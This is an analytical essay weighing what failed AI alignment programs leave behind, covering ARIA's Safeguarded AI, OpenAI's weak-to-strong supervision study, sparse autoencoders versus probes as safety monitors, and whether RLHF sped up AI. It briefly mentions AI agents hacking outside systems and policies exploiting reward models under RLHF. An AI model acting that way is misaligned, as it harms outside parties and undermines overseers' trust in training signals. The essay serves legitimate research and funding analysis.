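An empty warehouse scores 1, and the score shrinks as the stock grows. Tomorrow's expected score is

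0.6(2/3)ˣ⁺¹ + 0.4(2/3)ˣ⁻¹ = (2/3)ˣ,

which equals today's. Now stop the clock if the stock ever reaches zero. The expected score on any later day still equals the score at the start. It is also at least as large as the chance of having run out by then, because the score is 1 in that case and never negative. So the chance of ever running out is at most D(x) for the starting stock. With 23 pallets that is about 0.00009, which meets the 1 in 10,000 limit. Finding a suitable score for a neural network in a complicated setting may take an enormous search, but checking one is much easier.

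Dalrymple hoped that governments and companies would eventually agree to use the most powerful AI only inside systems like this. He thought they could agree to this if the work took less than 15 years and the restricted systems delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted ones. He also wrote that the program would be valuable if even one of its main demonstrations succeeded, so he had a version of the byproduct argument in mind from the start.

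ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit for the machine learning in steps 3 and 4. It cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen no winner anyway. AI models had improved faster than he had expected, and he now thought many of the abilities he had meant to pay for would soon arrive by default. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on power grids and other physical systems, though it let the existing ones finish.

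Nora Ammann, who has since taken over as director, set out the new plan in May 2026 in a revised thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*. The £18 million went to the mathematical toolkit, which provides languages for world models and specifications and software for checking proofs. Cybersecurity became the first application. Ammann also says the plan changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, a reason that matters more for alignment. The program now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce software and other designs with proofs that they work correctly. It is due to end in late 2027. Because it is still running, it is an example of a program changing its goal rather than a finished failure.

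Dalrymple's explanation amounts to saying that d in the credit formula from the section on fusion, the number of years by which the program would bring a result forward, had fallen close to zero for the machine learning. That can happen to any alignment program whose work overlaps with what AI companies do for profit. But neither his forecast nor the cancellation of the competition has settled whether anyone can train a large network that meets a useful specification. Researchers have done it for small problems. In a 2023 paper on Ammann's reading list, Žikelić and colleagues trained a controller for a simulated nine-room maze together with a certificate for it.

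The toolkit survived because it doesn't depend on the gatekeeper plan. A language for describing a power grid is just as useful to an engineer who has never heard of AI alignment. The August 2026 edition of *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's page for the program, lists 22 funded theory projects, of which 15 were active and seven closed. The closed projects include Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. ARIA doesn't say why the seven closed, and some may have finished. Two of the funded theorists, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper in April 2026 on how to combine Lyapunov functions for the parts of a system into one for the whole. A Lyapunov function certifies that a system settles down instead of drifting or oscillating. Control engineers have used these functions for decades, so the result could have users outside the program.

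The change of plan also means that more of the money ARIA reallocated will go to work that outsiders can see and check. Dalrymple wanted the machine learning done in a secure laboratory under strict confidentiality agreements, because its methods could help people misuse AI, but the toolkit is open-source by default.

Outsiders who already use the program's tools are harder to find. The current edition of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects, on subjects from containing AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. Another team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and modeled their work. ARIA funds all of these teams, so they don't count as outside users. The best evidence that outsiders will use the tools comes from HACMS, an earlier Pentagon project, which showed a decade ago that formally verified software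 could withstand determined attackers, even on a helicopter. Proofs of this kind have been too laborious for most software. If AI and the toolkit make them easy, the program will deserve credit for the toolkit's share of the reduction in work, but much of that reduction may come from better AI models that ARIA did not fund.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run many copies of it on the rest of the problem. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

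Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised 20%. In 2025, Arb Research, a small firm that reviews technical AI safety every year, found no named successor at OpenAI. The four-year plan ended more because of the company than because of the research, so its closure is very little evidence about whether it could have worked.

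The team's best-known result concerns a problem that any such plan has to face. People train today's AI systems partly by telling them which answers are good. If a system becomes much more capable than its supervisors, they will make mistakes that it could have avoided, and training might teach it to copy those mistakes. Nobody could test this directly in 2023, because no such system existed. Collin Burns and eleven colleagues instead let a small language model supervise a large one, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). The experiment went as follows:

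1. Train a small model on a task with correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have it answer new questions, and keep its answers, mistakes included.
3. Train a much larger model on those answers.
4. Train another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

Burns and colleagues then calculated what share of the gap the large model had closed:

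share recovered = (strong model with weak supervision − weak supervisor) / (strong model with correct answers − weak supervisor).

If the small model gets 60% of test questions right, the large model gets 75% after learning from it, and the large model could have reached 90%, the share is half, or 15 points out of a possible 30. A large model that only copied the small model would have a share of 0.

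On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was a far weaker model, on the level of GPT-2. Adding a training term that rewards the large model for being confident in its own answers, including when they differ from the supervisor's, raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, the weakest supervisors produced almost no gain. Developers also use reward models, which predict the answers that people will prefer, in reinforcement learning from human feedback. When trained as a reward model, the large model usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

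The tenth matters more for alignment than the 80% because it comes from the task closest to how companies train their chatbots. Burns and colleagues also pointed out two ways their experiment was easier than the real problem. Large models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so human mistakes may be easier for them to imitate than a small model's mistakes. The models may also have learned the tested skills from that writing, whereas nobody will have written down how to do things that no person can do.

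Researchers elsewhere soon explained part of the effect. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Moses Charikar of Stanford and two colleagues consider a model that predicts numbers. Let t be the true answers, w the weak supervisor's answers and s the strong model's answers after training on w. Suppose that the strong model can learn any answers in some set that contains t, and that the set is convex, so that a mixture of any two members is also a member. Training picks the member of the set closest to w. The line from w to that closest point then meets the line from there to t at a right angle or wider, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

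|w − t|² ≥ |w − s|² + |s − t|².

|w − t|² is the supervisor's average squared error and |s − t|² is the strong model's. The strong model's error must therefore be lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount they disagree. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the two disagree by 0.10, the strong model's error is at most 0.20.

This theorem also explains why the method stops working when a strong model can reproduce its supervisor's answers exactly. The two then never disagree, so the guaranteed gain is zero. More capable models can imitate more, so the theorem supports the worry that they will easily copy human mistakes, and it doesn't show how to prevent this. In 2024 researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, reproduced the basic effect with openly available models, but none of the changes they tried to the training method improved on it consistently.

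Researchers outside OpenAI have taken up weak-to-strong generalization, mostly machine learning theorists. They already studied how models learn from noisy labels, so some of this work would have happened without OpenAI. The OpenAI team behind the idea also announced $10 million in grants, partly funded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and listed the subject among those it would fund. That money may explain some of the papers that followed better than independent interest does.

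In June 2024, after OpenAI had broken up the team, Leo Gao and other former members also published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, with free code. Through another alignment program, whose members were losing faith in its goal, their tool has since reached people with no interest in superintelligence.

### Reverse-engineering neural networks

A neural network's designers choose its general layout, but training sets its billions of weights, and nobody can tell from the weights what the network has learned to do. Some alignment researchers hoped to work this out completely. Arb Research describes their goal as splitting a network into interacting parts, stating what each part computes, and checking that each part has the effects they think it has. This might let them detect a dangerous aim in a system that behaves perfectly in every test. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, universities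 and small nonprofits all took part, but the project had no single owner or budget.

An early obstacle was that individual neurons seldom represent a single concept. The same neuron may respond to academic citations, Korean text and web addresses, probably because networks store more concepts than they have neurons. This works as long as only a few concepts are in use at a time. Each concept is then a direction in the network's activity, spread over many neurons, and the directions overlap.

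A sparse autoencoder tries to find these directions. Let x be the list of a few thousand numbers that describes the network's activity at some point while it reads a word. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list f and then tries to rebuild x from it:

f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Vf + c.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The tables of numbers W and V and the offsets b and c start out random, and training adjusts them to make

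|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + ...)

as small as possible. The first part is the error in the rebuilt activity. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the entries of f to zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them active. The autoencoder therefore has to describe each x with a handful of entries, called features, out of perhaps millions. People then look at the texts that activate a feature and guess what it stands for. In 2024 Anthropic found one in its model Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers turned it up, the model began to bring the bridge into everything, and even claimed to be the bridge.

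Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a simpler rule, TopK, which keeps only the k largest entries of f. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activity. When they fed the reconstructed activity back into GPT-4, it performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. That is a serious shortfall for anyone who wants to understand the whole network, because the reconstruction lost as much performance as the other nine-tenths of the computing power had added.

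Google DeepMind also invested heavily in autoencoders, and in 2024 it released Gemma Scope, a free set of more than 400 of them for its open Gemma 2 models. Its interpretability team then tested whether the autoencoders' features were useful for detecting harmful requests, a practical safety task, and published disappointing results in March 2025. The usual tool for this task is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the request if the total is high enough. The team compared probes on the raw activity with probes that could use only autoencoder features.

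The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data, such as attempts to trick the model. A single autoencoder feature did not fit even the training examples. A probe with about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, which a safety monitor has to catch. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. A separate study of more than 100 datasets that year, by Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues, also found that autoencoders had no consistent advantage over simpler methods.

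DeepMind's interpretability team made sparse autoencoders, a favorite technique, a lower priority. In December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it also gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. The team now starts from a specific safety problem, tries the simplest method first, and judges its progress by measurable tasks. It kept its staff, its software and most of its skills through these changes.

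Gao published his defence of the ambitious goal within days. His own recent research is the best reason to take it seriously. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), he and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They then removed everything except the parts they thought a task needed, and checked whether the model could still do it. One task was to close quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit that remained, one neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and a later component copies the right kind to the end. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance.

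This gives Gao a test that researchers can fail, which many earlier claims about features lacked. But such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, so no company will build its main product this way. Anthropic's researchers have instead traced circuits in a full-sized commercial model. In 2025 they followed how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model represents Texas in an internal step, and replacing Texas with California at that step changes the answer from Austin to Sacramento. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. No work so far comes near a full understanding of a large model, though someone may still reach one.

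### Sparse autoencoders in biology

Meanwhile, biologists had found their own uses for sparse autoencoders. A protein language model learns from the sequences of millions of proteins, much as a chatbot's model learns from text, and it is just as hard to interpret. In *InterPLM* (2024), Elana Simon and James Zou of Stanford trained sparse autoencoders on one such model, ESM-2. They found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched known biological concepts, such as where a protein binds to other molecules, compared with at most 46 individual neurons per layer. Some features also fired on proteins that had no matching label in the database, and in a few of these cases the label was probably missing.

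The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, did something similar with Evo 2 (2025), a model trained on DNA from all kinds of life. An autoencoder found features in the model that corresponded to the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, and to DNA that viruses had left in bacteria. The autoencoder used a variant of the TopK rule from OpenAI's former Superalignment team. Goodfire, an interpretability company with safety aims of its own, helped to build it, so Evo 2 is only partly a case of outside use, and *InterPLM* is a clearer example.

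*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues, 2025) explains why the tool disappointed DeepMind but pleased biologists. DeepMind's team already knew it was looking for harmful requests, and anyone with labelled examples of a concept can train a probe for it directly. Biologists often don't know what a model has learned and want a list of candidates. Peng and Movva's group has used the same approach to look for what makes a headline attract readers. These users also lose little if the autoencoder misses half of what the network has learned, while a safety monitor that misses half is close to useless.

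A funder should credit the alignment program with only part of this. Bruno Olshausen and David Field used the basic mathematics in 1996 to explain cells in the visual cortex. In 2021 Olshausen, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and two colleagues applied a close relative of the method to language models, without aiming for complete understanding. Alignment researchers added scale, better training rules, and many free autoencoders and code. A fair guess is that without their work, biologists would have had equally good tools one to three years later. Having the tools sooner is still a real benefit to biologists, whom the work's funders did not have in mind.

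### Which outputs survived

The table sorts what each program has left behind so far. It includes minor byproducts, because a blank entry would wrongly suggest that the program had produced nothing.

| Output | Safeguarded AI | Superalignment | Reverse-engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | An open toolkit for models and proofs, unfinished | Code for weak-to-strong tests and TopK autoencoders | Free autoencoders and circuit-tracing software |
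| Datasets | Models of pharmaceutical supply chains | Little of note | Descriptions of features in open models |
| Trained people | Theorists who now work on verification | Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere | A DeepMind team with more practical aims |
| Negative results | None on training provable networks | Small gains for reward models | Features lose to simple probes |
| Theory | Ways to combine certificates | A Stanford theorem on when students beat supervisors | An account of how networks pack in concepts |

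Tools have spread most widely. A sparse autoencoder can be applied to the activations of any neural network, whether it models English or DNA, and people can use one without having a view on superintelligence. The theorem about weak supervisors has also spread, but mostly among theorists. This is consistent with the record of mathematical agendas, where outsiders made most use of the result that solved a problem they already had.

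People moved to new work faster than any other byproduct, since they can change employers in a week. Arb Research lists Leike among the safety researchers at Anthropic and Gao among those at OpenAI, so their experience still benefits alignment. Sutskever, by contrast, founded a company whose declared aim is to build safe superintelligence, and his training may speed up building it at least as much as making it safe. ARIA's money also brought in new people. *Category Theory*, an archived discussion among mathematicians, reports that it paid for a new Oxford branch of the Topos Institute, a mathematics institute in Berkeley. A funder who counts trained people as a byproduct should ask where they are likely to work next.

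Datasets are the scarcest of these byproducts, although the best case of reuse depended on them. Simon and Zou could tell what their features meant because biologists had spent decades labelling proteins in public databases, for reasons unrelated to AI. No comparable dataset exists for the internals of language models, partly because nobody knows the right labels, which reverse-engineering was supposed to find.

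The programs left negative results only where researchers finished an experiment and were willing to publish a failure. DeepMind's comparison was useful because it named a task, included a simple rival method and reported how both methods scored. Other laboratories could then stop spending money on the same idea or look for tasks where it works better. OpenAI learned nothing comparable about its four-year plan, and ARIA has no result on whether training for provability works at scale. According to an archived call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency had offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to write full proposals for that work. Some details may be too sensitive to release, given Dalrymple's worries about misuse, but ARIA could publish the rest at almost no cost so that the next group doesn't have to start from the beginning.

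## Do the byproducts come in time, and do they help?

Fusion research missed its deadlines, but astronomers and optical engineers could still use what its theorists had learned. Alignment may be different, because a catastrophe with misaligned AI could leave nobody to use a failed program's byproducts. Even without a catastrophe, a result may arrive after companies have built the systems that needed it, or it may help them build those systems sooner.

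### Survival as a condition

Let s be the chance that the world avoids an AI catastrophe even though the program has failed. Let u be the byproduct's value in ordinary use, for instance to mathematicians or biologists. The byproduct may also affect the danger itself, so let h be the change it makes to the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, and let L be the value of avoiding one. The value of what failure leaves is then roughly

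B = su + hL.

If the byproduct makes a catastrophe more likely, h is negative.

Estimates of s differ widely. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), David Dalrymple, the first director of Safeguarded AI, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. These figures put s between about 0.75 and 0.95, so accounting for survival reduces the ordinary value by at most a quarter. The true discount is probably a little larger, because both a program's failure and a catastrophe are more likely if alignment is hard. The ordinary value is close to zero for someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain.

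Much of this disagreement is about whether developers get more than one attempt. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his AI safety job last December, thinks they can fail many times and learn from it, because each new model is expensive and only somewhat better than the last. Jan Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, also hopes to improve safeguards with each model, but he told Transformer that the field is still working on "easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman. This year's incidents in which AI agents hacked into outside systems fit both views. Everyone survived these failures, but we can't learn from them what happens when a system is much more capable than the people watching it.

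The other part of the formula, hL, can easily be larger. Suppose a byproduct is worth $100 million in ordinary use, s is 0.9, and L is only $10 trillion, about a month of the world's economic output. The ordinary value is then $90 million. If the byproduct raises the chance of a catastrophe by one in 100,000, the expected harm is $100 million, which is more than the ordinary value. Nobody can measure h that finely. A funder who cares about safety therefore has to judge whether a byproduct raises or lowers the chance of a catastrophe, because its ordinary value is unlikely to outweigh that effect.

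There are three kinds of future in which the byproducts of a failed alignment program still count:

1. **Another method suffices.** Developers keep AI systems under control by improving their safeguards step by step, and the failed program turns out to have been unnecessary. Its byproducts have their ordinary value, as computability theory did after Hilbert, but h is close to zero.
2. **Advanced AI comes late, or governments slow it down.** Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, thinks that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the risk from misaligned AI to 7%. Extra years would help slow byproducts most, such as a new branch of mathematics that other people have to learn before they can build on it.
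3. **The result feeds an approach that works.** In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), Richard Ngo says he is excited about agent foundations as a way to align neural networks that companies will otherwise build without understanding them. A theory that its own program could not finish might still supply the missing piece, and h would be positive.

A funder can't simply add up the value in all three. A theorem that needs thirty years of further work may be valuable if governments slow AI down but useless to anyone trying to align a system next year.

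### How long results take to find a use

The table gives one byproduct from each historical case. Choosing the first major use of each takes some judgment. For example, researchers had other uses for cancer genes before there was a drug as successful as Gleevec.

| Byproduct | Result | Major use | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion: solitons | 1965 | Bell Labs researchers predict solitons in optical fibers, 1973 | 8 |
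| Hilbert's program: the universal machine | 1936 | Prototype of Turing's own computer, 1950 | 14 |
| NASA: the camera sensor | 1993 | Over a billion cameras a year, 2013 | 20 |
| Cancer viruses: cancer genes in normal cells | 1976 | Gleevec, 2001 | 25 |
| Vortex atoms: Tait's first knot tables | 1877 | Topologists test new methods on the tables, 1927 | 50 |
| Cyc: the knowledge base | from 1984 | No large outside use | 42 so far |
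| Nuclear aircraft: the molten-salt reactor | 1954 | No commercial electricity | 72 so far |

The median delay is 25 years, and finding a use for the last two byproducts tomorrow wouldn't change it. These seven hand-picked cases show that delays of decades are common, but they don't establish a typical delay.

Forecasts of AI progress leave less time than that, or barely as much. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* in September 2026 that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the typical forecast in July was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June, gives later dates. Its median expert expects AI to outperform even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation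 by 2050, and its median superforecaster (a person with an excellent record of predictions) expects this by 2047. Both dates assume that this happens before 2100, and the institute suspects that its experts are underestimating progress.

A result published today and used after 25 years would come into use in 2051, later than all of these dates. With the same delay as solitons, it would come into use in 2034, which is after the dates in the fast forecasts but well before those in the slow ones. Research funded by a new grant would also take several years to produce a result.

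Much of the historical delay came from waiting until somebody needed the result. Regulators approved AZT, the failed cancer drug, to treat AIDS only three years after researchers learned what causes the disease. Alignment researchers already need better methods, so a useful result might spread quickly among them. But neglect can also cause delay. A reader of Ngo's earlier essay, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, points out that Turing's and Post's papers of 1936 attracted almost no attention at first. The reader also mentions a 1927 paper by the mathematician Gabriel Sudan, which described a computable function that the simplest kind of step-by-step definition can't produce and wasn't recognized until 1979.

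### AI systems as users of old formalisms

AI systems might shorten the delay by doing the further work themselves. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* with 722 manuscripts written by a model it has not released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. If systems like this can do years of mathematics in weeks, they could develop a neglected formalism such as infra-Bayesianism without waiting for a generation of students to learn it. That would make an archive of half-finished theories more valuable.

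But the same systems could perhaps develop those theories themselves. If an AI system could reinvent reflective oracles in a month, already having them would save only a month.

How useful an old formalism is depends partly on whether the definitions or the proofs are the hard part. The manuscripts include work on the Riemann zeta function and the Hodge conjecture, subjects in which mathematicians settled the definitions long ago. In 1936, by contrast, defining a mechanical procedure was a large part of the achievement. Agent foundations is in a similar position because researchers don't agree on what an agent is. Lean can confirm that a theorem about agents follows from a definition, but not that the definition fits any system a company will build. For now, old formalisms are likely to be most useful for their definitions and unsolved problems, and least useful for theorems that a machine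 could prove again.

MIRI could help test whether having formalisms in advance helps AI models solve problems. Its private results from 2017 to 2020 never appeared in public, so AI models are unlikely to have learned them in training. Researchers could take a problem that MIRI solved in those years and give it to a strong model twice, once with MIRI's definitions and once with only an informal description. If the definitions made little difference, funders would have less reason to pay for formalisms in advance.

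Someone also has to check that an AI system's definitions mean what they appear to mean, especially if nobody is sure the system is aligned. A valid proof about a subtly wrong definition could be worse than no proof. People who have spent years on agent foundations are well placed to notice such mistakes. So the people a failed program trained may stay useful even after AI becomes better than they are at the program's mathematics.

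### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a byproduct of alignment research, came into use faster than anything in the table. It trains an AI system on people's judgments when nobody can write down a formula for what they want. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, from about 900 human choices between pairs of short clips. Five years later OpenAI used it in ChatGPT.

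For a chatbot, it works like this:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and a language model learns to imitate them. This is called supervised fine-tuning.

2. The model writes several answers to each of many new requests, and people say which they prefer.

3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

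1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices as well as possible.

4. The language model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The aim is to make the average of

r − β log(π/π₀)

as large as possible. Here π is the probability that the model now gives to its answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this step, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Without the penalty, the model tends to find strange answers that the reward model overrates.

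RLHF rewards whatever people approve of, so it works less well when they can't tell a good answer from a convincing one. Christiano and other alignment researchers knew this and meant RLHF as a first step. Around 2018 they had several plans for supervising systems more capable than people. Christiano's plan, iterated amplification, was to run many copies of a system that safely imitates people. Together the copies could do more than any person and, he hoped, would still be safe. Ngo writes that this next stage, to a first approximation, never came. If he is right, RLHF is a byproduct of an ambitious alignment program that has so far not reached its goal.

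OpenAI trained InstructGPT, which came before ChatGPT, on human judgments of its answers. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. This training therefore pleased the raters more than making the model over 100 times larger did. However, the smaller model was trained on the same kind of ratings, and Ngo passes on a warning from the researcher Beth Barnes that it was probably too closely fitted to the raters.

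### Did RLHF speed up AI?

Ngo argues that alignment researchers did a great deal to speed up AI, and that RLHF was central to this. At OpenAI, Amodei pushed for larger language models partly on the grounds that alignment research needed a model good enough to talk to about human values. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined WebGPT, a project to let a model search the internet, because a model that can look things up might be more honest. One person from that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". At DeepMind, the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving helped start the company's first large language model and then led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had expected the method to fail, but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

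ChatGPT then brought many billions of dollars into AI. Ngo doesn't claim to know that this was bad for the world, but he is more confident that people who set out to advance alignment faster than AI's general abilities did the opposite, and that they often fooled themselves about why.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, stands by his work on RLHF, though he says such research isn't automatically good. In the discussion under the post, he says someone else would probably have developed RLHF. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, already worked on reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3. Christiano also plays down RLHF's commercial importance, since imitating good answers works nearly as well. A critic in the same discussion guesses that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, mostly because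 of RLHF.

Neither side is neutral. Christiano helped invent the method, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI. Ngo worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, and says OpenAI's prestige was a large part of why he joined. Still, they disagree about several factual questions that evidence could help settle.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT's appeal came from RLHF rather than from imitation. Against Christiano, Ngo cites InstructGPT's win over a larger GPT-3, adding in brackets that the larger model had already been through supervised fine-tuning. This seems to be a misreading, because OpenAI's sentence mentions only GPT-3, and the fine-tuned model was the baseline for scoring all the models in the paper's chart. InstructGPT had learned from written examples as well as from feedback, so its win over plain GPT-3 doesn't show how much each contributed.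 Ngo's other evidence is an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which by his account had no RLHF and behaved erratically, but it may have differed from ChatGPT in other ways too. A better test would be to offer customers two models of the same size, one trained on examples alone and one also on feedback, and see which they kept using.

Christiano and Ngo also disagree about how soon someone else would have done the same work. Schulman's interests support Christiano's view, while Hassabis's doubts support Ngo's. Ngo adds that the people most likely to have done it instead were also alignment researchers. Each researcher could therefore truthfully say that someone else would have built it, even though alignment researchers as a group made it come sooner. My guess is that without any of them, a chatbot as popular as ChatGPT would have arrived six months to two years later.

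The third dispute, where Christiano's defense is weakest, is whether speeding up AI early slows it down later. Christiano argued that holding RLHF back would leave people underestimating AI for longer and make progress more abrupt once they caught on. Ngo replies that work done earlier usually lets people do more later, especially if AI begins to speed up its own development. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising capable models, finds most of Christiano's reasoning solid but says this argument of Christiano's looks bad or half-baked in hindsight.

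Marks makes a better case for RLHF by looking at its benefits. He accepts many of Ngo's examples of acceleration, but he thinks today's models could do a lot of damage and mostly refrain from it. Ngo answers that much of what has gone well was luck. Whoever is right, if other people would soon have developed RLHF anyway, alignment researchers deserve little blame for the acceleration and equally little credit for the models' better behavior.

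One of Ngo's readers argues that even useful work of this kind may not help if it comes early, because companies have to make their models follow instructions before they can sell them and so will solve that problem when they reach it. On this view, solving it sooner gives nobody more time afterwards and leaves fewer years for slow research that companies won't pay for. Another reader objects that the argument proves too much, because a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on but not enough to make the world stop and wait for a solution.

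*Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* argues that alignment researchers as a group have mainly brought advanced AI closer, and that this reduces hope in worlds where alignment fails. The best remaining option in those worlds is to slow down, and a byproduct that speeds up AI makes that harder.

RLHF is therefore the opposite of a stranded result. Its ordinary value is enormous, since so many people use chatbots trained with it, but it isn't clear whether h is positive or negative. RLHF spread quickly because companies could sell what it produced, and it may have done harm for the same reason.

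### Can deep theory do harm too?

Ngo's view that MIRI's plan "failed gracefully" has held up so far, since nobody has shown that agent foundations made AI noticeably more powerful. But in the discussion of the retrospective, Wei Dai, an early contributor to the field, says MIRI had intended to go on to build a self-improving AI with a small team. He recalls hearing some time after 2016 that it was recruiting for a serious push towards general AI. Ngo asked him for a source and thinks a solved theory would have left MIRI much less confused about strategy. If Dai is right, the plan failed gracefully partly because it failed before MIRI got as far as building such an AI.

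MIRI's research might have been dangerous if it had succeeded, even if MIRI had built nothing. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that very capable AI is unlikely to be aligned without a science of artificial minds, but that such a science would probably make AI more powerful well before it solved alignment. A reader of Ngo's retrospective adds that scientific insights have more uses than engineering does, so they can also advance AI more. The reader cites Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's work on defining machine intelligence, which arguably helped people say what general AI would be. Legg went on to co-found DeepMind, though that doesn't prove that the definition improved DeepMind's systems.

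The features that help outsiders use a result also help those who want more powerful AI. Google, whose theorists built on reflective oracles, is one of the companies racing to build advanced AI. Their paper probably does little to speed Google up, but a practical theory of how agents learn together would do more, for the same reasons it would be valuable to other users.

For now, theory looks less likely to do harm than RLHF was, because it is further from a product and fewer people can use it. The same slowness that limits harm may also keep theory from helping in time, and AI systems that can develop a formalism in weeks would weaken this protection.

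## Putting byproducts into a grant decision

A funder comparing two grants needs a figure for B, the value of what failure leaves. The earlier checks on cause, timing and harm can all go into one formula:

B = gross value × share caused by the program × share that would not have come anyway × chance of arriving in time to matter − expected harm.

Gross value is what a byproduct would be worth to everyone who might use it, averaged over all the ways the program could fail, including failures that produce no byproduct.

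The share caused by the program excludes what other people contributed. Alignment researchers gave biologists better sparse autoencoders, for instance, but neuroscientists had worked out the basic mathematics in 1996. The share that would not have come anyway is the part of the program's own contribution that nobody else would have made. If a tool will be useful for 20 years and the grant brings it forward by six, that share is 6/20, or 0.3. The two shares are easy to confuse, and a funder who halves one because a rival laboratory is close behind would be double-counting if they halved the other for the same reason.

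The chance that a result arrives in time to matter depends on both whether the world survives and how long it takes before anyone uses the result. Expected harm includes only the harm the program adds.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team wants money for a complete-solution program in alignment. The funder measures everything in points, and a point could stand for $100,000 of benefit or any other fixed amount. The byproducts have a gross value of 100. The program would cause half of that value, 30% of its contribution would not have come anyway, and there is a 40% chance that the byproducts arrive in time. The expected harm is 1 point, so

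B = 100 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 − 1 = 5.

Only a twentieth of the gross value is left. Success would be worth V = 1,000, and the best other use of the money is worth A = 15. The grant makes sense if pV + (1 − p)B is greater than 15, where p is the chance of success and B is the value of the byproducts if the program fails.

| Chance of success | Expected value of success | Expected value of byproducts | Total | Fund without byproducts? | Fund with byproducts? |
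|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 4.9 | 24.9 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.2% | 12 | 4.9 | 16.9 | No | Yes |
| 0.2% | 2 | 5.0 | 7.0 | No | No |

At 2% the funder can ignore the byproducts. At 0.2% they would have to be worth just over 13 points to justify the grant, and they are worth 5. They change the decision only in between. Without them, p must be above A/V, which is 1.5%. With them, it must be above

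(A − B) / (V − B) = 10/995,

or about 1%. So a B of 5 matters only if the chance of success is between 1% and 1.5%.

Few people can estimate the chance of solving alignment that precisely. If a funder's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.1% and 10% on a logarithmic scale, it has about a 9% chance of landing in the range where byproducts change the decision.

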